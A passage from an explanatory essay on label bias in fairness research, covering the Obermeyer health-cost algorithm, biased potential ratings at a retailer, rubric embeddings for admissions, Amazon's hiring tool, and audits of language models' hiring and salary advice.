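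A model can be unfair even if it does not amplify disparity. For example, a model that selected the 400 high-contributing men and 400 women who were not high contributors would not amplify disparity. Yeom and Tschantz give a similar example, and say that failing their criterion counts against a model but meeting it does not necessarily clear the model.

They don't expect either assumption to hold exactly in practice, so they also propose a compromise in which a fraction α of the difference in the label reflects a difference in the construct. Setting α to 0 is equivalent to "we're all equal", and "what you see is what you get" implies that α is 1. With α = 0.5, a model could select 42% of men and 34.5% of women, which halves the original difference. If the chosen α is too low, the test reduces accuracy, and if it is too high, the test allows amplification.

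α can't be determined from the data, just as the two worlds couldn't be distinguished from the data, and Yeom and Tschantz leave its value to social research and public dialogue. The explained share of a pay gap, such as Blau and Kahn's 62%, can't be used as α, because unequal treatment may have shaped the characteristics that account for that share.

The choice of assumption often depends on what the prediction is for. Dunkelau and Duong consider software that flags university students who are likely to do badly, so that staff can help them. They accept that grading is biased, yet choose "what you see is what you get" because a student's final average follows from the grades already recorded. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent low final grades, but the argument fails if the university wants to know who has understood the material, because the biased grades then create a construct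 gap.

### When biased labels do little harm

A biased label can still lead to correct decisions. In the example with the work sample, high-contributing women scored 0.6 because of the gap, but women who were not high contributors scored 0.05. An employer with enough jobs for everyone who scored above one half would have hired all 800 high contributors and nobody else. The label was wrong for 160 of the high-contributing women, but it didn't change the ranking within each sex. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) shows that some forms of bias always preserve this ranking, so a separate cutoff for each group can correct the decisions.

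Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that adding a fairness constraint can sometimes produce the right cutoffs even when the size of the gap is unknown. They assume that the best possible rule selects the same share of each group and makes errors at the same rate in both. Suppose that 90% of the people this rule selects are qualified, but half of all qualified women are wrongly recorded as unqualified. Only 45% of the women the rule would select then have positive labels. A model trained only to minimise errors on these labels will reject them all, because rejection matches the label 55% of the time.

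If the model must satisfy equal opportunity on the faulty labels, it can reject all the women only if it also rejects all the men, which would cause many errors because most of the men's labels are right. The best rule satisfies the requirement even on the faulty labels, because the labeling errors affect qualified women at random and the rule therefore selects the same share of those still labeled qualified as of all qualified women. Blum and Stangl show that this rule also makes the fewest errors of any that satisfy the requirement, provided that the group with correct labels is large enough and the features are informative enough. In their model, demographic parity can fail if qualified women are also missing from the data, because the best rule would then select a smaller share of the women who remain.

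This result differs from the opening example, where a model passed equal opportunity on the label and still missed 160 women, because the features in that example predict which labels are wrong. In Blum and Stangl's model, nothing in a woman's features indicates whether her label is wrong. But a model that predicts income perfectly must have features that separate the 160 high-contributing women with low incomes from the 240 with high ones. Real data often include such features. A highly capable woman is more likely to have a low income if she works 24 hours a week or cares for the elderly, and Adult records both hours and occupation. The theorem also relies on the "we're all equal" assumption that the groups are equal.

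Prejudice in the training data can lead an algorithm to favor the group that was discriminated against. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, study selective labels, as when an employer learns how productive people are only by hiring them. In a hypothetical example, applicants with identical résumés have productivity spread evenly from 0 to 100. A prejudiced manager, who can judge their productivity at interview, hires men above 50 but women only above 70. The men hired then average 75 and the women 85. An algorithm trained on their measured productivity will predict 85 for any woman with that résumé and 75 for any man, even though applicants of each sex average 50.

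Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. For it to happen, the decision-maker must use information missing from the data, such as the interview, and hold one group to a stricter or looser standard. The label must also measure the outcome without bias. An algorithm that instead learns to predict the manager's decision reproduces the prejudice, because fewer women were hired. So does one that treats everyone who was turned down as unproductive.

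They illustrated the result with records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013, including more than 350,000 searches. They discarded some searches to imitate police with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model trained to predict whether the police would search someone put more of them there. Because they created the bias themselves, the exercise confirms the theorem's logic but doesn't measure how biased the actual police records are.

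An income label is closer to the manager's decision than to measured productivity, since income depends on whom employers hire and promote and how much they choose to pay. A model trained on it should tend to reproduce their prejudices. The effect of training on performance ratings is harder to predict, because both effects can operate at once. If supervisors marked every woman in the hiring example ten points too low, the algorithm would predict 75 for both women and men, and its predictions would look fair despite two separate injustices.

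## Health spending as a measure of health need

Economists have to infer the gap between income and contribution from theory and indirect evidence, because nobody records what each worker contributes. In one American medical case, researchers could measure the gap between the label and the construct because they had data on both for the same people. The construct was a patient's need for care, and the label was the amount spent on that care. Hospital records listed each patient's illnesses, which gave the researchers a fairly direct measure of need, and they could also see how the gap affected real decisions.

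### The programme and the score

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. Enrolled patients get extra primary care appointments and dedicated nurses who help coordinate their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

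Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used scores at a large academic hospital. The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. It does not use race. At this hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

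Using the score this way assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme and that they will also cost the most. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the second assumption. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They had each patient's scores, later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. Researchers who study commercial algorithms rarely get such data and usually have to guess why a disparity arises.

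### Illness at equal scores

Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for everyone. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that implies about 30% higher mortality.

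Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme without this disparity. They replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure, 46.5%, reflects how many White patients the simulation had to replace with Black patients to make the two groups equally sick at the margin. It is not the share of Black patients among the hospital's sickest 3%, because the simulation swapped patients only in that direction and never gave a place to a very sick White patient whose score was too low. The simulation also used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a hospital choosing in advance can only predict. A working model that predicted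 illness would select a smaller share of Black patients.

Average scores and costs alone would have hidden the problem. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of the score and the average White patient at the 50th, so the software appeared to rate Black patients as slightly needier. Black patients also cost more on average, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for White patients. But they had 58% more active conditions (1.90 each compared with 1.20), while their costs were only 12% higher.

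### Why equally sick patients cost less

Because the label is in dollars and illness is a count of conditions, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the costs of patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients. When they compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Suppose two equally sick patients have expected costs of $31,000 and $29,200. A programme that takes patients with expected costs above $30,000 would take only the first.

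Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues take two broad explanations from earlier research. Poorer patients, who are more often Black, may live far from a clinic, have no transport, or be unable to leave a job or children for an appointment. Race can also affect care more directly, through doctors' prejudices or patients' distrust of doctors. In a trial in Oakland, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

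The hospital's data can't show how much each explanation contributes, but the types of spending offer a clue. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they got less care early in an illness and more once it had become serious. Care-management programmes are meant to prevent this pattern.

### A check against the label would have passed

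The software did its stated task well. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. With R for the score, the results were

E[cost | R, White] ≈ E[cost | R, Black]

E[illness | R, White] < E[illness | R, Black].

At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the scores only against cost would have found almost no racial difference, and the small difference would have suggested that the software slightly underestimated Black patients' costs. Because Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, predicting cost more accurately could not have removed the bias.

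Such an audit was also normal practice in the industry. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, contrasts this with the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. The device is less accurate for Black patients, but its target is the right one, so comparing its readings with true oxygen levels shows the error. A wrong target can be detected only if someone states what the model should predict and compares its scores with that. The team worked with dozens of organisations and reports finding wrong targets far more often than poor performance on the right ones.

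### Training the same model on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and left out race, and they differed only in the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

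| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but none does badly on the others. Patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions account for 18.2% of avoidable costs, nearly as much as the 18.7% for those selected by the model trained on total costs. Yet the share of selected patients who are Black is almost twice as high under the chronic-conditions model. A developer who compared the three models only on predictive performance would see little reason to worry about the choice of label.

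Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix this kind of bias by changing the label, without a new statistical technique for separating predictions from race. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-analyses the case with different risk factors and shows that the choice of inputs matters too.

### How the vendor and regulators responded

Reporters identified the vendor as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, two New York state departments told the company to prove that the software was not racially biased or stop using it, according to GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. In a letter to the company, they called the results unlawful whether or not anyone had intended them.

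Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that UnitedHealth welcomed the researchers' confirmation that the model was "highly predictive of cost". The company added that the score was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important.

The hospital's records suggest that doctors corrected very little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random, with the same enrolment rate at each score, would have made the share 18.3%. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors' involvement plainly did not remove the disparity, though these simulations don't isolate their judgment exactly because they leave out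 practical obstacles to enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attends.

The vendor also repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the vendor then replaced future cost as the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. In this test on existing records, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. As of 2019, the researchers and the vendor hoped to include the improvement in a future version of the product.

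Other organisations then asked for help. Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* describes an initiative, founded in November 2019, that helps health systems list their algorithms and check them for bias. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer later said the team had found similar results with other partners, in and outside health care.

### How far the findings extend

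Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst interviewed by Fierce Healthcare, objected that the study covered one medical centre's use of the tool, and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. The vendor's replication largely answers this objection for the score, because the same disparity appeared nationally. It doesn't show that other hospitals used the same thresholds or that their doctors corrected the disparity as little. The 17.7% and 46.5% figures therefore describe one hospital and should not be applied to the 200 million people whom all such tools score. Rival products that predict costs probably have the same bias, since the difference in spending is not specific to one vendor, but the size of the bias could vary with the patients and the inputs.

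The sample also had no uninsured patients, for whom the gap between need and spending may well be wider. The main comparison was between Black and White patients, so it provides little evidence about other groups or about subgroups such as Black women.

The measure of illness is also incomplete, because a chronic condition enters the record only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, warn that a negative label may reflect a missing test rather than the absence of disease. If Black patients saw doctors less often than they needed to, some of their illnesses would be missing from the count, and the true disparity would be larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

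Sicker patients also do not always benefit more from extra care. A patient with six advanced conditions may gain less from a nurse's phone calls than one with two conditions that are just getting out of control. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal question, which hospitals avoid by assuming that the sickest gain most. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that systems with accurate predictions sometimes fail to improve people's lives. The retrained models would offer places to sicker patients, but the experiment did not test whether those patients became healthier.

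### Detecting the faulty label from a small sample

Obermeyer and colleagues needed tens of thousands of detailed records to find this fault. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tried to find it with 1,024 records, half from Black patients and half from White patients. Their method, AEquity, uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it. AEquity measures how fast the rebuilding errors shrink as the sample grows, and uses this to estimate how many records a model would need to learn a group's patterns. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, the estimates for the two groups should be about the same.

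Gulamali and colleagues applied this method to the three labels from the 2019 study. Their estimates are on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 means that one group needs twice as many records as the other. Among patients labeled high-risk by total costs, the difference between Black and White patients was 0.47, or about 1.4 times as many records. The difference was also significant for avoidable costs, but not for chronic conditions. This agrees with Obermeyer and colleagues, who had found chronic conditions to be the least biased label. In the low-risk group, the difference was significant for all three labels, but again smallest for chronic conditions.

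In the example of the two worlds, no dataset of features, groups and labels could prove that a gap exists. AEquity gets around this by assuming that Black and White patients with the same label should have records of similar complexity. That assumption can fail even when the label is sound. Gulamali and colleagues also tested mortality in a national health survey. They found a difference of 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five, and chose five-year mortality as the less biased label. But deaths are among the most certain facts in a medical dataset, so the larger figure probably reflects differences between the groups' records more than errors in the label.

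AEquity looks useful as an inexpensive warning or for choosing among existing labels. In the health-spending case, the candidate labels included a better one, which was already known to be better. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that when every available label is distorted, experts have to produce new ones, which can be slow and expensive. They also acknowledge that the method can't identify the cause of a distortion without data on that cause.

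### Whether validity testing would have caught the error

Jacobs and Wallach use this case to argue that developers could have found the fault by testing construct validity. Costs lack content validity as a measure of health need because they depend on access to care as well as on health, a problem that developers could have identified without looking at the data. Costs also lack predictive validity because Black and White patients with similar costs differed in health. Jacobs and Wallach also consider consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a measure. Here, using costs gave fewer places to the patients who already received less care.

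Adebamowo and colleagues argue instead that cost would have passed a conventional test of construct or predictive validity as a reliable measure of how much care people use, and so the model would have passed too. They propose a wider review of "representational veracity", meaning whether data still represent people truthfully and responsibly for the purpose at hand. Unlike a test of construct validity, this review would also cover whether the construct is ethically the right one.

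Their conclusion depends on the difference between using care and needing it. Cost measures the use of care well, but the hospital wanted to know who needed care, and the software's stated purpose was to predict need. A test of cost as a measure of need would have failed in the way Jacobs and Wallach describe. On this case, they have the better argument about what validity testing can do.

Adebamowo and colleagues describe more accurately what testers might have done. The actuaries checked predicted costs against actual costs, and UnitedHealth's first public defence was that the model predicted cost well. Even a tester who had named need as the construct might have looked only at the overall correlation between cost and illness, which is high. Comparing the score with other vendors' scores, as a test of convergent validity, could also have been falsely reassuring, since those scores often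 also predicted costs. Testing exposes the fault only if it compares illness between racial groups at the same score.

Jacobs and Wallach also had the benefit of hindsight. They suggest that a failure of discriminant validity was visible in the racial make-up of the selected group, only 18% of whom were Black. But Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so 18% could have looked high to anyone who didn't know how much sicker these patients were.

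In practice the two proposals would lead to much the same check. Adebamowo and colleagues have reviewers first ask what the construct is and whether the proxy tracks it in every population, which is a question about validity. The proposals differ more when an organisation openly chooses a construct that others find objectionable. An insurer might say that it wants to give nurses' time to whoever will cost the most, and a prediction of cost is valid for that purpose. The objection would then be to the insurer's aim, and testing the measurement could not settle it.

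Saving money was one aim of these programmes, so Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable. But they note that the programmes don't lower spending overall. They work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even an insurer concerned only with savings would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs. In the experiment, using avoidable costs as the label raised the Black share of the selected group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

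## Evaluators' ratings as a measure of merit

Employers and universities rarely have a record of merit comparable to a hospital's record of illnesses. People disagree about what counts as success. A school of public policy, for example, could look at its students' grades, their later salaries or their years in public service. Whichever it chooses, it sees the outcome only for the applicants it admitted.

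Many developers train models on past human judgments. Admissions officers score every applicant, including those they reject, so no labels are missing. An employer can use its past hiring decisions or its employees' performance reviews, though rejected applicants have no reviews. Each of these labels is an evaluator's opinion of a person's merit, and it has a construct gap if evaluators systematically underrate some groups.

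### Performance and potential at a retail chain

*"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) compares managers' forecasts about employees with the employees' later performance. It uses data on 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retailer from 2011 to 2015. Each year, supervisors gave every employee two ratings from 1 to 3, one for past performance and one for potential, meaning what the person could contribute in future. The two ratings form a grid known as a Nine Box, which many large firms use. The retailer did not show employees their ratings, but managers with a vacancy often asked for a list of employees with good ratings.

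Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating, but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating. Each year 12.6% of the men and 11.0% of the women were promoted. Benson, Li and Shue's *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) splits this gap of 1.64 percentage points with an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Women's lower potential ratings account for 0.90 points, or 55%. Their higher performance ratings would, by themselves, have put women 0.16 points ahead.

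Women's later performance did not justify their lower potential ratings. Among employees with the same two ratings, women's performance ratings a year later were 0.033 points higher than men's on a three-point scale. This difference is small, but it is about a fifth of the largest difference that a potential rating predicts, the 0.17 points by which employees with high potential ratings later outscored those with low ones. Managers nevertheless gave these women lower potential ratings again the following year.

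A later performance rating is also a supervisor's opinion, and supervisors may have been generous to women. Benson and colleagues think this unlikely, because employees never saw the ratings and a good performance rating improved a woman's chance of promotion about as much as a man's. Sales records, which the firm had for 1,062 of the rated employees, also provide some evidence that does not depend on opinion. The women in this group sold more per hour than the men, relative to goals the company set centrally. Their performance ratings were 0.095 points higher than the men's, and their potential ratings were 0.116 points lower. The women's higher sales are therefore consistent with their performance ratings but not with their potential ratings.

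Good salespeople do not always make good managers, so sales alone are not enough to judge who has the potential to manage. But the pattern also held among newly promoted people. In their new jobs, women got better performance ratings than men who had started with the same ratings. Women did not leave the firm more often than men. They took only about 0.05 months more leave a year, and managers would have had to expect about four extra months to justify the gap in potential ratings.

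Benson and colleagues, in *Data and Code for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025), attribute the gender gap in potential ratings to stereotyping and to managers' efforts to keep staff who might leave. Men were 32% more likely than usual to quit after a colleague was promoted instead of them, and women were 12% more likely. Managers tended to give higher potential ratings to people they expected to leave, which accounts for 12 to 14% of the gap. To that extent, a potential rating measures an employee's bargaining power, which is a failure of content validity.

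The evidence that the firm promoted the wrong people is weaker. Benson and colleagues looked at employees who were promoted only because their kind of job had many openings that year. Among these employees, the women later performed better than the men, which suggests that the firm had held women to a higher standard. In the 2025 figures, however, the difference is about 0.05 points, small enough to be due to chance.

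A model trained on this firm's potential ratings would learn to mark women down, while one trained on the performance ratings would not. Promotion decisions would also be a poor label, since they depend heavily on the potential ratings. Yet the potential ratings do contain useful information. Benson and colleagues estimated that ignoring both potential and gender would reduce the promotion gap by 65%, but that the people promoted would perform less well. Raising the potential rating by one step for women with top performance ratings would close the gap and improve later performance, but managers could easily defeat that policy by giving women lower ratings to begin with.

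### Adding a known bias to admissions scores

At the retailer, nobody knew exactly how inaccurate each rating was. Islev, Gaebler and Goel avoided this problem in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* by adding the bias themselves. They used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions round. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had given every application a score between 4 and 20, and most scores were between 10 and 17.

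The experiment treats these scores as the true merit of the applicants, Y*. The researchers then created a biased label, Y:

men: Y = Y* + Z

women: Y = Y* − Z

Z is a random number drawn separately for each applicant, with an average of b and a standard deviation of 1. The study varied b from 0 to 2.5. When b is 1, a man and a woman who both have a true score of 14 receive labels that average 15 and 13, respectively.

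A model can't use essays and letters directly, so the researchers converted them into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Each application became a list of about 1,000 numbers, including a few facts such as test scores but not the applicant's gender. The researchers fitted a linear model to predict the biased label and always tested it on applicants whose data had not been used to fit it.

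Leaving out gender made almost no difference, because the embeddings revealed it. A separate model that predicted gender from the embeddings had an AUC of 99.6%, where 50% is random guessing and 100% is a perfect model. Ceccon and colleagues used AUC to test how well features reveal a group.

### How the bias gets into the predictions

Islev and colleagues measure a model's bias the way economists measure discrimination with fictitious applications. They used a language model to produce a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and memberships. For instance, an Eagle Scout could become a holder of the Girl Scout Gold Award. The bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

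Let π(x) be the probability, judging only by the embedding, that application x comes from a man. The average gap is b for men and −b for women. As with the income labels, the error in a prediction is the average of the two gaps, weighted by the chance that the applicant belongs to each group:

b × π(x) − b × (1 − π(x)) = 2b × π(x) − b.

Switching an application from its female to its male version changes π(x), while the final −b stays the same and cancels. So

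bias with the biased label = bias with the true label + 2b × (average change in π).

The model's bias equals the bias it would have if the evaluators were unbiased, plus the evaluators' bias multiplied by how clearly the features reveal gender. If the features revealed nothing about gender, the evaluators' bias, however large, would add nothing to the model's.

In these data, switching versions changed π by 91.2 percentage points. The bias with the true label was −0.67 points, meaning that the model favoured the female versions even before anyone altered the labels. The formula then gives the following figures, and the measured biases matched them almost exactly.

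| Average advantage added for men (b) | Difference between equally good men's and women's labels | Bias of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.24 |
| 1 | 2 | +1.15 |
| 2.5 | 5 | +3.89 |

To see the effect on admissions, the researchers supposed that the programme admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. The share of women among them fell steeply as b rose, almost to zero at 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men replaced better qualified women. An advantage of 2.5 is extreme, since it creates a five-point gap between equally good men and women when most scores fall within a seven-point range.

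### Three ways of removing gender

The formula suggests making the features less revealing. The study examines three common methods for doing so and finds a different fault in each.

*Orthogonalization* transforms the embedding to make it statistically independent of gender while keeping as much other information as possible. Any decision based only on the new features then satisfies demographic parity, even if one group is better qualified. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are women, but women make up 120 of the 200 best. Orthogonalization would admit about 100 women, and so reject roughly 20 who deserved a place. Islev and colleagues ruled it out for this reason without testing it. In practice, the method often removes only some of the information about gender, which would make the effect smaller.

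*Redaction* removes explicit signs of gender before computing the embedding, for example by replacing "she" with "they". Both versions of an application become the same text, so the measured bias is always zero. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.2%, presumably from what people had studied, done and written about. It can therefore still learn that applications typical of women have lower labels, and an auditor who only swapped names and pronouns would not detect this.

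*Marginalization* scores the male and female versions of each application and averages the two. This also removes the measured bias by construction, but it assumes that any difference between the versions is unfair. With unaltered labels, the female version of an application might score 14.67 and the male version 14. Averaging them gives 14.33, so a woman loses a third of a point and a man gains a third. In the study's next step, the difference disappeared once the model had better information about applicants, which suggests that women had not been getting an unfair advantage.

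### Scoring applications against expert criteria

Islev and colleagues propose choosing features for their relevance instead of trying to remove gender from everything else. With admissions staff, they listed 396 criteria an evaluator should consider. Of these, 335 concern the academic record, such as marks in microeconomics or calculus, 39 concern letters of recommendation, 14 the essays and 8 work history. A language model scored every application on each criterion. The researchers call the resulting scores a rubric embedding and trained the same kind of linear model on them.

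The rubric model had almost no measured bias at any value of b. This is nearly guaranteed, as it is for redaction, because changing a pronoun should not change a calculus mark. The admissions results are better evidence. At every value of b, the rubric model admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. The result was similar when the researchers judged the class by grades and standardised test scores.

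The rubric model was the most accurate at predicting the true score, but the models that used text embeddings, with or without the rubric, were more accurate at predicting the biased label. A developer who compared the models in the usual way, by their accuracy on the label, would therefore have chosen one of the embedding models. The extra information in the embeddings mostly helped those models reproduce the bias. A theorem in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* implies that this can happen.

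The rubric does not protect women against every kind of bias, because the model still learns from the labels how much each criterion should count. If women more often have experience in public service, and evaluators underrate women, the model may learn to give public service too little weight. Good applicants of either sex who had worked in public service would then lose points, and more of them would be women. Islev and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the share of women admitted in their experiment stayed stable even when the added bias was large.

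The simulation favours the method, though. The added error depended only on gender and chance, whereas real evaluators may underrate women particularly when they apply with a technical background or after a career break. The researchers also built the rubric with admissions staff, then judged it by how well it recovered scores from the same admissions process. If those scores undervalue some kinds of applicant, the "truth" and the rubric could both have the same bias, and the experiment would not detect it. Letters of recommendation pose a similar difficulty. Swapping pronouns tests whether the language model reads a letter differently when it describes a woman, but not whether the professor wrote a weaker letter because the student was a woman.

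A good rubric also takes a lot of work. The team read the programme's guidelines, watched evaluators score applications and sat in on committee discussions. One benefit is that staff had to decide openly which qualities should count. A developer who simply trains a model on past scores skips this step.

### Two explanations of Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known case of a model trained on a company's past applicants is a tool that Amazon began to build in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the tool, based on interviews with five people who knew the project. It rated applicants from one to five stars. Its developers trained 500 models, each for a particular job and location, on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 they had found that the tool did not treat men and women alike for technical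 jobs. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

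The usual explanation for why Amazon's hiring tool discriminated against women is that it copied past hiring. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that software that looks for résumés like those in its training data will almost certainly reproduce the existing workforce. If Amazon's managers had underrated women, résumés with the word "women's" would have had worse labels than equally good résumés without it, and the models would have learned the difference.

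Islev and colleagues suggest that accurate labels could produce the same penalty if the features omitted something relevant to the job, a problem statisticians call omitted variable bias. Suppose that experience with very large computer systems adds two points to an engineer's true rating, and that 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have it. If the features don't record this experience, the best prediction credits a man with 1.2 points for it and a woman with 0.8. The word "women's" on a résumé would then lower the predicted rating by up to 0.4 points, even though the evaluators had rated everyone correctly. An experienced woman would lose out because the model uses her gender as evidence about her experience. The penalty would disappear if the developers recorded the experience itself.

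The researchers show that a linear model's bias can be calculated by multiplying the change in each feature between the female and male versions by the weight the model gives that feature, then adding the results. A model can therefore be biased even when its labels are correct. For example, when the researchers left the scores unaltered, the model trained on text embeddings favoured women by 0.67 points, but models that also had detailed information about academic performance showed practically no bias. Gender was probably a proxy for grades that the embeddings captured badly.

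Some details of the Amazon case fit this explanation. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Models with so little useful information about skill could easily have relied on signs of gender. But the same details also fit biased labels, and Dastin's report does not state exactly which outcome the models learned to predict. Without Amazon's data, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributed.

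If such a tool penalizes women because features are missing, adding them will reduce the penalty, and the existing labels can stay. But if the labels are biased, richer features can increase the penalty, because they help the model identify women.

### Language models that rate people

Employers now also use language models to judge applicants directly, without training the models on the employers' own past decisions. Researchers usually test these models by changing only the name on an application.

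In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 whether an applicant should advance to a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. Every later model showed either no significant difference or a preference for Black names, of up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

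Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias related to names. When the models compared two résumés, however, the order of the résumés significantly affected which one the model chose. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) likewise finds that such effects of a test's design can be as large as the demographic differences the test is meant to detect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave female candidates lower scores when the job advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness. The main cause was an explicit statement of the candidate's demographic group, which few real résumés contain.

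These experiments test for unequal treatment but cannot measure a construct gap, because the applicants are fictitious and nobody knows how well they would do the job. If a firm used the models' ratings as labels, any preference for certain names would become a group-dependent error. But ratings from a model that ignores names can still have a large construct gap. For example, the model might give every applicant with a career break a low rating and so underrate many capable mothers.

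*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) compares models' ratings with a known truth. The study gave models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a user described as male or female, and asked whether the answer was correct. Wherever the difference was statistically significant, the models accepted women's answers more often, including wrong ones. The construct here is whether the answer is right and the label is the model's verdict, so the difference is a construct gap that favours women. Marking a multiple-choice test is much simpler than judging merit, so the result is weak evidence of the size of the gap in hiring.

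The same study found the opposite pattern when users asked what salary to request. The models often suggested substantially less to women than to men, and less to Black and Hispanic people. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) also reports lower suggested salaries for non-White applicants, but higher ones for women.

The largest of these studies, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), supports the finding of lower salaries for women. It analysed 86,000 queries from invented professionals seeking help with a job negotiation. In the main experiment, with 80,000 queries, only first names and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men than for women with the same qualifications. The difference was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The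 models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although no user had mentioned children or preferences.

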